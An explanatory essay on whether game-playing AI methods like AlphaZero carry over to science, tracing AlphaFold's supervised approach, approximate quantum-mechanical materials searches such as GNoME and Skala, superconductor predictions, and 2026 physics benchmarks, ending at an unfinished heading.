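A Diplomacy program has the exact rules of its game, but a protein simulation has to use approximate ones. In 2017 and 2018, several people suggested that methods like AlphaZero's might solve protein folding anyway. Their forecast is a rare test of whether success in games predicts success in science, because they made it in advance and the outcome is clear.

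A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Reading the sequence from DNA is cheap. To find the shape, researchers usually had to grow crystals of the protein and fire X-rays at them, which took about a year and about $100,000 for a typical protein. Since the 1970s, researchers had tried to calculate the shape from the sequence instead.

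### The forecast

When they announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, Silver and Hassabis listed protein folding first among the "structured problems" that similar techniques might solve. Nature's *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go* reported the reasoning from the press briefing. Folding, like Go, has well-known rules and a clear goal, but too many possibilities for a computer to try them all. Crystallography is slow, so there were few measured structures to learn from, and a system that generates its own experience looked attractive.

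Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, also hoped the method might find a room-temperature superconductor. In Nextgov's *DeepMind Has a Bigger Plan for Its Newest Go-Playing AI* (2017), Tim Salimans, then at OpenAI, called the algorithm a possible first step but "not general enough to directly apply" to such problems.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) described how self-play might work for protein folding. Chemists knew the rules "roughly well enough to calculate specific scenarios", and the online game Foldit had already turned folding into a contest for points. A machine could play a similar game and try to beat its own best score. But Chelsea Finn, a robotics researcher quoted in the article, pointed out that self-play had succeeded only in settings that people could simulate perfectly.

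### Foldit's score

In 2008, researchers at the University of Washington released Foldit, a game in which players earn points for pulling and twisting a protein on the screen into stable, plausible shapes. In 2011, players correctly predicted the structure of an enzyme from a monkey virus, and later that year they helped redesign another enzyme, making it 18 times as active, according to *Protein design by citizen scientists*. Hassabis told the BBC in *DeepMind co-founder* that the players seemed to have trained an intuition that brute-force programs lacked, and that AI might be able to mimic it.

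Foldit's points come from an approximate formula for the protein's energy, so the game is an exact domain for scoring points but an approximate one for finding out how a protein folds. *DeepFoldit* (Panou and Reczko, 2020) trained a reinforcement learning agent inside the game. The agent learned to raise the score on small proteins, including some outside its training set, but a higher score doesn't guarantee a shape closer to the real one. Researchers knew the players' model of the viral enzyme was right because it fitted X-ray data.

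### What DeepMind tried first

DeepMind started its protein project in 2016, almost as soon as the team returned from the match against Lee Sedol. Kahn (2020) reports in *Know when to fold ’em* that the team's first instinct was to treat folding exactly like Go and use deep reinforcement learning. But a protein has even more possible shapes than Go has moves, and folding has no second player. "You're sort of playing against Nature," Hassabis told Kahn. John Jumper, who joined in 2017 and later led the project, also recalled early work on reinforcement learning and energy minimisation as wrong directions, according to an interview summary in TBPN Digest's *AlphaFold creator John Jumper on turning a 50-year biology challenge* (2025). Neither account describes the experiments, so it is unclear how far the attempt went.

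The main obstacle to applying AlphaZero's methods to protein folding was probably the lack of an exact way to check results, not the lack of an opponent. AlphaTensor and AlphaProof later used those methods without an opponent, but they could check every result exactly. A program folding a simulated protein can only check its result against an approximate energy formula.

The team soon found that it was simpler to use supervised learning, in which a network predicts a structure from a sequence and training reduces the difference between the prediction and a measured structure. The first AlphaFold predicted the distances and angles between amino acids, and a conventional program then found a shape to fit them. At the 2018 round of CASP, a competition to predict protein structures, AlphaFold got the highest score on 25 of the 43 hardest proteins, while the next-best team did so on three. But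 it matched the accuracy of X-ray crystallography on only about three of the 104 targets.

### How AlphaFold 2 learned

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the redesigned system, AlphaFold 2. Its main inputs are the protein's sequence and the sequences of related proteins, mostly from other organisms, lined up so that corresponding positions match. It can also use measured structures of a few similar proteins, if any exist.

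The related sequences contain evidence about the shape. Suppose positions 20 and 85 on the chain touch when the protein folds, and one has a positive charge and the other a negative charge. A mutation that reverses one charge makes the two positions repel, and the protein may stop working unless a second mutation reverses the other charge. Among 100 related proteins, we might find 50 with positive then negative, 50 with negative then positive, and none with the same charge at both positions. If the two positions varied independently, around 50 of the proteins would have the same charge at both. The absence of such proteins suggests that the positions are close together in the folded protein.

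The network keeps a table of inferences about every pair of amino acids and updates it repeatedly as it processes the sequences. Many of the updates involve three amino acids at a time, because distances have to be consistent. If A is within 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of B, and B is within 5 of C, then A and C can't be more than 10 apart. The last part of the network places every amino acid in three-dimensional space and estimates how accurate each placement is. The system then feeds its output back through the network several times to refine it.

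AlphaFold 2 trained on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held about 140,000 of them at the time. It also used several sequence databases, one of which covered 2.2 billion proteins.

One step in AlphaFold 2's training resembles self-play. Jumper and colleagues used a trained network to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences and kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing three quarters of its examples from these predictions and one quarter from measured structures. Adding the predictions made the system considerably more accurate. In AlphaZero's training, however, the rules determined the result of every self-generated game. AlphaFold 2 had no such check on its predictions, only a confidence estimate learned from measured structures. It could reach high accuracy by training on measured structures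 alone.

An energy formula played only a minor role. After the network predicted a structure, a standard physics program used the formula to adjust the atoms' positions slightly and lower the energy. This removed distorted bonds and overlapping atoms, but it didn't improve accuracy on the usual measures.

The data alone was not enough either, since every other team could download the same archive. An outside group found that AlphaFold 2 trained on 1 per cent of the data beat the first AlphaFold trained on all of it, TBPN Digest reports. Jumper (2023) said that networks designed for images or text would have needed many more structures than the archive contained, so his team built knowledge of geometry and evolution into the network. In *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*, Jumper (2024) recalls that they worked for a time without evolutionary data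 to learn how to build in the physics. When they brought it back in a new design, the results were almost immediately better.

### The blind test

CASP's organisers collect protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet released. They give the proteins' sequences to the competing teams and compare the predicted structures with the measured ones. No team can tune its system to the answers, so the validation is unusually strict.

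In 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted the positions of protein backbones with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. With all atoms included, the errors were 1.5 and 3.5 ångströms. CASP also scores predictions out of 100, and its organisers consider a score of 90 or more equivalent to an experimental result. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92 across all the proteins and 87 on the hardest ones.

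John Moult, who founded CASP, wondered whether DeepMind had somehow seen the answers, Kahn reports. He asked the biologist Andrei Lupas to test the system on a protein whose structure could not have been leaked, because nobody knew it. Lupas had tried for almost a decade to work out the structure from X-ray data. With AlphaFold 2's prediction as a guide, he solved it in half an hour.

The system was also accurate outside the competition. Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 protein chains that were newer than its training data and had no close match in that data. The median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms.

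### Why measurements worked better than simulation

A folded protein is typically only about 10 kilocalories per mole more stable than an unfolded one, a small difference between large opposing effects. If an energy formula is wrong by 0.05 kilocalories per mole for each amino acid, always in the same direction, the errors in a protein of 300 amino acids add up to 15 kilocalories per mole. That is enough to make the wrong state look more stable, and a better search would then only find that state more reliably.

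Simulating folding is also slow. Atoms vibrate so quickly that a simulation has to advance in steps of about two quadrillionths of a second, so simulating a protein that folds in a millisecond takes 500 billion steps. At 500 million steps a day, a good speed for a small protein on one graphics chip, one run would take nearly three years. An agent learning by trial and error would need a great many runs.

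Some proteins also fold properly only in the presence of another molecule, which a simulation would have to include. AlphaFold 2 can often predict the right shape for a protein that folds around haem (the iron-containing group in blood) without being given the haem, because many of the structures it learned from included such molecules.

Evolution was another source of real results. Organisms whose proteins failed to fold tended to leave fewer descendants, so the surviving sequences are a record of changes that real proteins tolerated. AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on this record, and its accuracy drops substantially when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large sequence databases, the average CASP score fell by 6.1 points, mostly because predictions for a few proteins became far worse.

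### Did the forecast come true?

On one reading, the forecast came true. DeepMind, which had mastered Go, named protein folding as a target, and three years later CASP's organisers declared the problem solved. *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024) presents Go and chemistry as the same kind of task, in which a system learns a model of its environment and uses it to guide a search. AlphaFold also benefited from DeepMind's work on games. David Silver, who led AlphaGo, is a co-author of the AlphaFold 2 paper. Hassabis said in Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved* that experience with games helped the team persevere when early versions of AlphaFold 2 performed worse than the original AlphaFold.

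Others can reply that the forecast was about a method, and a different method solved the problem. In an interview with Williams (2020), in *Inside DeepMind’s four-year mission to solve one of biology’s greatest challenges*, Jumper said that one could trace some ideas from AlphaGo to AlphaFold, but that a protein is not "an environment an algorithm interacts with". Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, credits decades of experimental work on protein structures, along with earlier statistical methods, as the foundation for AlphaFold.

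The method matters more than the laboratory for predicting which sciences AI will transform. The argument in 2017 was that known rules could make up for scarce data, but the rules were too inexact and too slow to compute with, and the data were less scarce than they seemed. Hassabis says in his lecture that a suitable problem needs lots of data "and/or" an accurate and efficient simulator, but without the simulator, data can be hard to get. A Go program can generate another million games on demand. Scientists took about 50 years to collect 140,000 protein structures, which would cost $14 billion at $100,000 each, so a field without a comparable archive can't simply copy AlphaFold.

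AlphaFold's success doesn't show that reinforcement learning in a physics simulator could never fold proteins. DeepMind seems to have dropped that approach early, once it found an easier one.

### What still needs an experiment

DeepMind has released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold predicts the result of one kind of experiment. It is not a model of the entire cell, as Jumper stressed in Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026), and it does not capture how a protein moves. About 30 per cent of proteins in organisms whose cells have a nucleus may be disordered, with no fixed shape to predict. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and potential drugs, but researchers still treat its predictions as a starting point for experiments, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind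 broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*.

Predictions and experiments can also conflict. Williams reports that in 2020 a biologist told DeepMind that its predicted structure for a coronavirus protein contradicted a 2006 study. The team spent a month trying to make AlphaFold agree with the study and failed. A measured structure later showed that AlphaFold was mostly right. The 2006 measurements were sound, but researchers had misinterpreted them.

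Better protein structures remove only a small part of the cost of developing a new drug. Jumper told TBPN Digest that this costs roughly $1 billion and that more than 90 per cent of clinical trials fail. Companies still have to show in patients that a drug is safe and works.

Biologists increasingly use predictions to decide which experiments to do. Jumper's example is midnolin, a human protein that helps cells break down other proteins. Researchers ran AlphaFold on midnolin together with almost 500 proteins whose levels depended on it. In about 40 per cent of the predictions, midnolin gripped part of the other protein like a clamp. The researchers removed the gripped part from about ten of these proteins in the laboratory, and nine were no longer broken down. The tenth was still partly broken down until they also removed a second site where AlphaFold had predicted midnolin could grip it.

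## Materials, searched with approximate quantum mechanics

AlphaFold could avoid simulating atoms because it learned from structures that laboratories had already measured. People looking for a better battery or magnet often want a crystal that nobody has made yet, so they can't measure it. But they know the equation its electrons would obey, and the electrons largely determine a material's strength, colour and electrical conductivity.

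Searching for materials seems suited to a method like AlphaZero's, with the laws of quantum mechanics in place of the rules of chess, but computers can apply those laws in full only to very small groups of atoms.

### Known rules that nobody can apply

For a material in a steady state, the Schrödinger equation is

Ĥψ = Eψ

The *wavefunction*, ψ, gives a number for every possible arrangement of the electrons. Ĥ stands for operations on ψ that account for the electrons' motion, their attraction to the atomic nuclei and the repulsion between each pair of electrons. E is the total energy. The repulsion prevents us from solving the equation for one electron at a time, because where each electron is likely to be depends on where all the others are. ψ therefore has to cover every combination of positions.

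One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. On a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, each electron has 1,000 possible positions, so the 28 electrons have 1,000^28 = 10^84 arrangements. Electrons are interchangeable, so many of these are duplicates, but more than 10^54 remain, compared with about 10^50 atoms in the Earth.

Chess also has more positions than any computer could list, but AlphaZero considers one position at a time and computes the result of a move in a tiny fraction of a second. A single state of the salt, by contrast, involves all the arrangements at once. According to Du in *The Scientist and the Simulator*, the equations of quantum physics can be solved in practice only for systems of up to tens of atoms.

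### Density functional theory

In 1964, Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the lowest energy a material's electrons can have depends only on their *density*, ρ, which measures how thickly they are spread at each point in space. On the coarse grid above, the density is a list of just 1,000 numbers. A year later, Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham turned this result into a practical method, *density functional theory* (DFT), by splitting the energy into four parts:

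E = T + V + U + E_xc

T is the kinetic energy of imaginary electrons that have the same density but don't repel one another. V is the electrons' attraction to the nuclei, and U is the repulsion within the cloud of charge as a whole. Computers can calculate all three. The *exchange–correlation* term, E_xc, covers everything else, including the effect of electrons avoiding one another. A correct rule for getting E_xc from the density has been proved to exist, but nobody knows it.

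DFT is therefore exact in principle but approximate in practice. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have to choose among hundreds of approximations to the missing term, often by checking which one has matched experiments on similar materials.

The simplest approximation is the *local density approximation* (LDA), which treats the electrons at each point as if they belonged to a uniform gas of the same density, ρ. Physicists know the energy of such a gas very accurately. Most of its exchange–correlation energy is proportional to ρ^(4/3), so doubling the density makes that portion about 2.5 times as large in the same volume. But electrons in a crystal crowd around the nuclei and thin out in between.

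The error from such an approximation is in the equations themselves, so verification can't find it. Researchers instead have to validate each approximation against measurements or more accurate calculations.

### What a band gap costs

In a pure semiconductor or insulator, no electron can have an energy within a certain range, called the *band gap*. Its width determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. Silicon's band gap is about 1.1 electronvolts (eV).

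The time an LDA calculation takes grows roughly as N³, where N is the number of electrons. GW, a more accurate method, accounts for how the surrounding electrons weaken the repulsion between any two of them. The time its standard form takes grows as N⁴. Suppose a 128-core computer needs one minute for an LDA calculation with 100 electrons and, for simplicity, that GW takes N times as long as LDA.

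| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

The method that takes less computation is often badly wrong. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K* (Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 materials for comparison, and LDA underestimated the band gap of every one, by an average of 1.41 eV.

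Großmann, Thieme and colleagues (2025), in *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory*, compared four versions of GW with measured band gaps. The best was off by about 0.3 eV on average, or 21 per cent. They used several million processor-hours in total, and for the most demanding versions they could only attempt crystals with at most six atoms in the repeating unit. A more rigorous version wasn't always more accurate. One that removed the method's dependence on its starting point overestimated band gaps by about 15 per cent and did worse on average than the best forms of DFT, until the researchers added a further correction.

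A finished GW calculation still has the error of the GW approximation, so nobody can promise to predict the band gap of an arbitrary material to within 1 per cent, however long they let the calculation run.

### The crystal in the computer and the sample on the bench

Even an exact solution of the Schrödinger equation for silicon would describe only a pure, perfect crystal. Replacing one silicon atom in five million with phosphorus makes the material conduct hundreds of thousands of times better at room temperature. To predict how a particular piece of silicon will behave, we would need to know which impurities it contains, how much of each, its temperature, and whether its atoms form a regular crystal, none of which the equation provides.

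A material's strength and the way it fractures depend on flaws much larger than an atom, such as the boundaries between crystal grains and the misaligned rows of atoms called dislocations. The physicist Lin-Wang Wang led a team that won a special Gordon Bell Prize in 2008 for cutting a calculation on 13,824 atoms from an expected four to six weeks to two or three hours. Yet according to 凤凰网, he maintains that no calculation in materials science is ever large enough. A block of silicon with 13,824 atoms would be less than seven nanometres wide, and the grains in an ordinary metal are often more than a thousand times wider.

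### Hassabis's superconductor

A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance. The ones in practical use work only when very cold, which is why most MRI scanners need liquid helium. In 2017, Hassabis hoped that AlphaGo Zero's method might find a room-temperature superconductor, a discovery he called the Holy Grail.

According to Quartz's *DeepMind wants to find the next miracle material*, he named two conditions for applying the method to a new problem: a realistic simulator, so that the system can try things much faster than in reality, and a number to maximize or minimize. For superconductors, the number could be the *critical temperature*, below which electrical resistance vanishes. The materials scientists whom Quartz interviewed doubted that anyone could build the simulator.

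Evan Reed of Stanford pointed out that no physics program could predict the critical temperature of a high-temperature superconductor. He added that an ordinary piece of material has around 10^23 atoms, with almost countless possible arrangements. Gerbrand Ceder of Berkeley thought the equivalent of AlphaGo Zero's data would have to come from a machine that makes compounds, measures them and decides what to try next. Companies such as Periodic Labs are now building such machines. Valentin Stanev of the University of Maryland thought the problem needed quantum computers.

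Reed's point about critical temperatures seems stronger than his point about numbers. A perfect crystal repeats the same small unit, so a simulation often needs only a few dozen atoms. But if nobody knows how to calculate the critical temperature, the search has no reliable score to improve.

### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

DeepMind's best-known materials project, GNoME, had the more modest goal of finding stable crystals. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes the system.

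In this kind of search, a crystal counts as stable if no combination of other crystals with the same overall ingredients has a lower energy. Suppose two pure elements, A and B, have an energy of zero, and the compound AB has an energy of −1 eV per atom. A candidate with the formula A₃B could split into one unit of AB and two spare atoms of A, which together average −0.5 eV per atom. The candidate is stable only if its energy is no higher than that, so an error of 0.1 eV per atom, such as calculating −0.55 instead of −0.45, can change whether it counts as stable. Even a candidate correctly calculated at −0.55 would no longer count as stable if someone found a new compound A₂B at −0.9 eV per atom, because A₂B and a spare atom of A average about −0.68.

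GNoME began with about 69,000 crystals with known DFT energies, and trained neural networks to predict the energy of a crystal from its atoms and their arrangement. It generated over a billion candidates, mostly by swapping elements in known crystals. The networks picked the promising ones, DFT calculated their energies, and the results became training data for the next round. After six rounds, more than 80 per cent of the networks' picks were stable according to DFT, compared with less than 6 per cent at the start. A second search started from chemical formulas alone and tried 100 random arrangements of atoms for each. Its success rate rose from under 3 per cent to 33 per cent.

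GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in earlier databases. When these structures were also compared with one another, 381,000 remained stable, raising the total number of stable crystals from 48,000 to 421,000.

This loop of searching, scoring and retraining is similar to AlphaZero's. But AlphaZero scored its games by the rules of chess, and GNoME used DFT as its "ground-truth oracle", as Du puts it. The 80 per cent success rate measures how well the networks predicted DFT's results. Their typical error of 0.011 eV per atom is also measured against DFT, so it could shrink to zero without DFT becoming any more accurate.

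Merchant and colleagues looked for signs that the search had exploited flaws in their version of DFT. They recalculated the energies of the new crystals with two or three elements using a more accurate approximation, and 84 per cent remained stable, compared with 90 per cent for an existing database. GNoME's crystals were therefore only slightly more likely to have appeared stable because of the original approximation. This is reassuring, but the two approximations could share other errors.

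Experiments provided a more independent check. GNoME's starting data came from March 2021, and by the time of the paper other researchers had made crystals that matched 736 of its predictions. That is about 0.2 per cent of the list, but it isn't a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the rest.

### Are they new, and are they useful?

The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri published a prominent criticism in 2024. They welcomed the method but found little evidence of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. Many of the compounds looked to them like minor variations on known ones, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium. They also objected to calling a compound a "material" before anyone had shown that it was useful.

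DeepMind stood by its claims and pointed out that scientists elsewhere had independently made hundreds of the predicted crystals. This is good evidence that the list contains real compounds. However, crystals that chemists made without GNoME's help are probably among the easiest to think of and make, so they are weaker evidence about the predictions furthest from existing chemistry, such as crystals with five or more elements, where GNoME would contribute most.

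Temperature is another reason to be cautious about calling a crystal new. GNoME's calculations are for crystals at absolute zero with every atom in a fixed place, but chemists often make such compounds in a furnace, where heat favours disorder. At 1,000 kelvin (about 730 °C), mixing two elements at random in equal amounts lowers the free energy by kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, or about 0.06 eV for each atom involved. That is more than five times the networks' typical error. A crystal that looks new because two similar elements alternate in it may therefore turn out, in the laboratory, to be a known one with those elements scattered at random.

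The dispute is partly about what counts as a discovery. GNoME greatly increased the number of plausible candidates. They include 528 promising lithium-ion conductors for batteries and about 52,000 layered materials, which may be useful in electronics. Roughly 1,000 such layered materials were known before. Du repeats a popular estimate that finding all 2.2 million structures would have taken about 800 years of traditional experiments. The comparison is misleading because experiments would have produced actual samples.

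### How much of a winner's score is real

A search through a long list favours good candidates as well as those with large errors. In a simple model, we can calculate how much of the winner's score comes from its quality and how much from error.

Suppose each candidate's true quality follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model's error follows the same distribution and is independent of the quality. Each candidate's score is its quality plus the model's error, and we keep the candidate with the highest score.

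| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | True quality if the model had no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The highest of 1,000 standard normal values is about 3.24 on average. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest score averages about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's score.

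Searching still helps, because a candidate worth 2.3 is better than about 99 per cent of the others. But half of the apparent gain is error, so the winning material will probably fall short of its predicted value when someone makes it. Luise and colleagues describe a similar problem in practice, where computer screening often sends too many candidates to the laboratory and a large fraction of them fail.

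In general, if the error has a standard deviation of σ, the winner's true quality is the error-free figure divided by √(1 + σ²). If a faster model lets us screen a million candidates instead of 1,000 but doubles the error, the winner's true quality is 4.86/√5, or about 2.2, slightly less than before. Halving the original error while still screening 1,000 candidates raises it to 2.9.

The best remedy is to measure more than one candidate. If a laboratory makes the simulator's top 100 candidates out of a million and keeps the best one, that material scores about 4.6 on average, close to the 4.9 expected with a perfect model. An inaccurate simulator can therefore be very useful for making a shortlist, even if its top-ranked candidate is poor.

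### When the largest errors win

These figures assume that the errors follow a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. A score of 6.9 is therefore far more likely to come from a good material with a large error than from an average material with an even larger error of 6.9.

Approximate quantum mechanics can be accurate for most candidate materials and very wrong for a few, perhaps because their electrons interact unusually strongly or because the calculation settled on the wrong magnetic state. Luise and colleagues tested their own approximation on 55 groups of chemical problems, and the average error ranged from 0.06 kilocalories per mole in one group to 12.7 in another.

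Suppose the errors have the same standard deviation but follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. The model then overestimates about one candidate in 4,800 by more than 10. With 1,000 candidates, the top-scoring one has a true quality of about 0.65. With a million, the top score is usually above 60, but that candidate's true quality is about 0.06, barely better than a random pick. No material has a true quality near 60, so almost every extreme score belongs to an ordinary material that the model badly overestimated.

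In this case, a larger search makes the result worse. Researchers can reject implausibly good scores, or repeat the calculation with a different approximation, as Merchant and colleagues did. But a second approximation helps only if it doesn't fail on the same materials.

### Faster and more accurate calculations

Since 2025, researchers have made GW much faster. The method in *StochasticGW-GPU* (Thomas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaces sums over all the electrons' possible states with averages over random samples, as a pollster questions a thousand voters instead of the whole country. The number of samples doesn't have to grow with the size of the material, so the computing time grows only slightly faster than N. The researchers used about 1,000 GPUs to calculate energies for silicon clusters with up to 35,144 electrons in minutes. By the N⁴ rule used above, that calculation would take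 the 128-core computer nearly three million years. *Efficient GW band structure calculations using Gaussian basis functions* (2025) reports that a laptop can do a complete calculation for a single-layer semiconductor in about 24 hours.

These results show that GW can run faster than the pessimistic forecast, but they don't make its answers more accurate. Thomas and colleagues achieved a statistical precision better than 0.03 eV, which measures how closely their random sampling matches the GW answer. On average, GW's answers still differ from experiment by about ten times that amount.

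Progress on accuracy has come from learning the missing term in DFT. Luise and colleagues, at Microsoft, trained a neural network called Skala to supply it. Skala starts from the formula for an even gas and multiplies the contribution from each point by a factor f that depends on the electrons around it:

E_xc = −C ∫ (ρ↑^(4/3) + ρ↓^(4/3)) f dr

Here ρ↑ and ρ↓ are the densities of electrons with each of the two spins, and C is a known constant. The training data were about 400,000 energy differences, mostly from calculations that are highly accurate but too slow for anything except small molecules. On a standard set of problems in the chemistry of the lighter elements, Skala's weighted average error was 2.8 kilocalories per mole, compared with 3.2 for the best of the tested approximations that require more computation. The usual target is 1 kilocalorie per mole. At room temperature, an error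 of that size in the energy barrier to a reaction changes the reaction's predicted speed about fivefold.

Skala was trained only on molecules and single atoms, so crystals are a hard test of how well it generalizes. Pototschnig and colleagues found that its average error on their 15 band gaps was 0.43 eV, less than a third of LDA's and about the same as that of HSE, a popular but slower method. The best of these methods are now so close in accuracy that the choice of experimental figures can change their ranking. If boron arsenide's band gap is 1.82 eV instead of 1.46, as one measurement suggests, HSE comes out ahead of Skala. Großmann and colleagues consider their best version of GW accurate enough to identify doubtful measurements.

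But an error of 0.43 eV is still roughly the difference in photon energy between red and green light. In another test, Skala underestimated the size of all ten crystals. Its training data included very little on transition metals, which many battery materials and superconductors contain. Reliable training data is also hardest to calculate for materials whose electrons interact strongly.

Other learned models are faster substitutes for DFT. Xinhua's *China's new-generation large atomic model tops performance in materials discovery* (2026) reports that the DPA4 model leads the main benchmark for predicting crystal stability and trains about ten times as efficiently as its predecessor at the same accuracy. Such models usually learn from DFT calculations, so they inherit DFT's errors, as Luise and colleagues point out.

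No law of nature guarantees a fast and accurate approximation for every material, but people don't need one for every material. AlphaFold succeeded without a general solution to the physics of folding, and Skala became more accurate as its training data grew, without needing more compute per calculation. Skala's progress makes it hard to argue that human theorists had already found nearly the best approximations. However, nobody can yet predict an arbitrary material's band gap to within 1 per cent, and a better approximation wouldn't reveal what impurities a sample contains.

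### Superconductors since the forecast

Approximate calculations have helped find superconductors, though not by AlphaGo Zero's method. According to *Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2* (2025), most discoveries over the past century were accidental, but researchers predicted superconductivity in certain hydrogen-rich compounds before experiments confirmed it. These compounds hold the record for critical temperature. One of them, lanthanum hydride, superconducts at about 250 kelvin (−23 °C), but only at more than a million times atmospheric pressure. Theorists can estimate critical temperatures for such *conventional* superconductors, in which atomic vibrations pair up electrons. Reed's objection applies to other families, such as copper-based superconductors, which still have no agreed theory.

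Machine learning now helps narrow the search and led to the two new superconductors in that paper's title. News reports can greatly exaggerate such finds. TechNews' *人工幾十年只找到 20 種，AI 一出手就發現兩種室溫超導體新材料* (2026) announces two room-temperature superconductors in its headline, but the article describes room temperature only as a goal.

*Machine learning-accelerated search of superconductors in B-C-N based compounds and R3Ni2O7-type nickelates* (2025) lists 12 predicted conventional superconductors, with a highest predicted critical temperature of 44.8 kelvin. That is above the 39 kelvin of magnesium diboride, the record for a conventional superconductor at ordinary pressure, but far below room temperature, which is about 293 kelvin. Because 44.8 is the highest of many predictions, the true value is more likely to be lower than higher.

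The tests used to check such predictions also need validation. *Generating is not discovering* (2026) proposes a physics-based test for superconductors that AI systems suggest, and calibrates it on six known superconductors and one negative control. Seven materials are enough to catch a test that doesn't work at all, but far too few to reveal an error that affects one candidate in thousands.

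## Physics, from calculation within a theory to tests against nature

For most materials, physicists know which equation to solve but can't solve it exactly. In other cases, the calculation is correct but the equation is wrong.

In 1846, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's law of gravity to work out that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off its expected path, and observers found Neptune near the position he predicted. In 1859, he reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's law predicted. The excess is now measured at 43 arcseconds a century, or about a hundredth of a degree. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, but nobody found it. In 1915, Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, accounted for the 43 arcseconds without an extra planet.

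Le Verrier could use Newton's equations to calculate how the known planets should move, but not to determine whether a mismatch with observation came from a missing planet or from the law itself. A simulator built on those equations would never have shown the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's precession. Working out what a theory implies is much like mathematics, but finding out which theory is true requires evidence from outside the simulator.

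### Fifty unpublished problems

In spring 2026, Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, gave a leading AI model a problem he had solved but never published, so the model couldn't have memorised the answer. The model got it wrong but did better than he expected (Kagan-Kans, 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*). Raju and his colleagues then asked other specialists for similar problems.

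*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting 50-problem test, published in October. Each problem had to relate to current research and have an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and absent from the literature. Some contributors used unpublished results from their notes. More often, contributors changed the parameters of a calculation in one of their own papers and redid it. A world expert could typically solve a problem in a day or less, but a specialist in a neighbouring field would need much longer.

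One problem is to calculate the Page time of a "black string", a stretched-out relative of a black hole. The Page time is roughly when information starts to come back out. A published paper solves a similar problem in five dimensions. A physicist would have to find that paper, adapt its equations to four dimensions, and solve them numerically, taking care at the end points, where ordinary methods fail. Raju, who co-wrote the paper, needed about a day.

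The table shows how many of the 50 problems each model solved, and the average cost per problem at list prices.

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without it | Cost per problem with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 |

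Each model took the test only once under each condition, so differences of a few problems may be due to chance. Some contributors had also used AI tools to solve their problems, so a few answers may have leaked.

At first, Astra seemed to have got several more problems wrong. But when the researchers consulted the contributors, the contributors found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers turned out to be right. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin admitted to Kagan-Kans that he had written one of the faulty solutions. These disagreements could be settled without measurements because the questions were only about what a theory implies. Even a problem about fluid flowing over a flat plate required a solution of the standard equations and was marked without wind tunnel tests.

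The one problem Astra missed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. The solution involves some play on the question's wording. Chandra and colleagues kept the problem because researchers often have to work backwards from imprecise data to the physics behind them. No other model solved it either, but a single trick question is weak evidence of how well models can infer laws from data.

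Raju doesn't plan a second version. He told Kagan-Kans that contributors had already supplied the hardest problems they could, and that models have more or less reached "the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do". He could still give the models open research questions, but he couldn't mark their work without known answers. So the test can no longer measure further improvement in the best models' calculation.

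It did not measure the earlier stages of research. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist first has to construct a theory, choose a good question about it and turn that question into a calculation. In their experience, which they stress they haven't quantified, AI agents tend to propose uninteresting problems and are poor at switching from a problem that is too hard to an easier one still worth solving.

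*FrontierPhysics* (2026) describes 56 tasks that 42 physicists based on their own research. In each task, an agent has to review the literature, plan and carry out the work, and write a paper. None of the 26 model configurations passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts, or 27 per cent. The usual weaknesses were loose reasoning and a lack of expert intuition, while gaps in physics knowledge mattered less. The marking is stricter than in TheoPhysEval, because an attempt has to pass every automated test as well as the essential items on an expert's checklist.

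### What the Yang–Mills proof established

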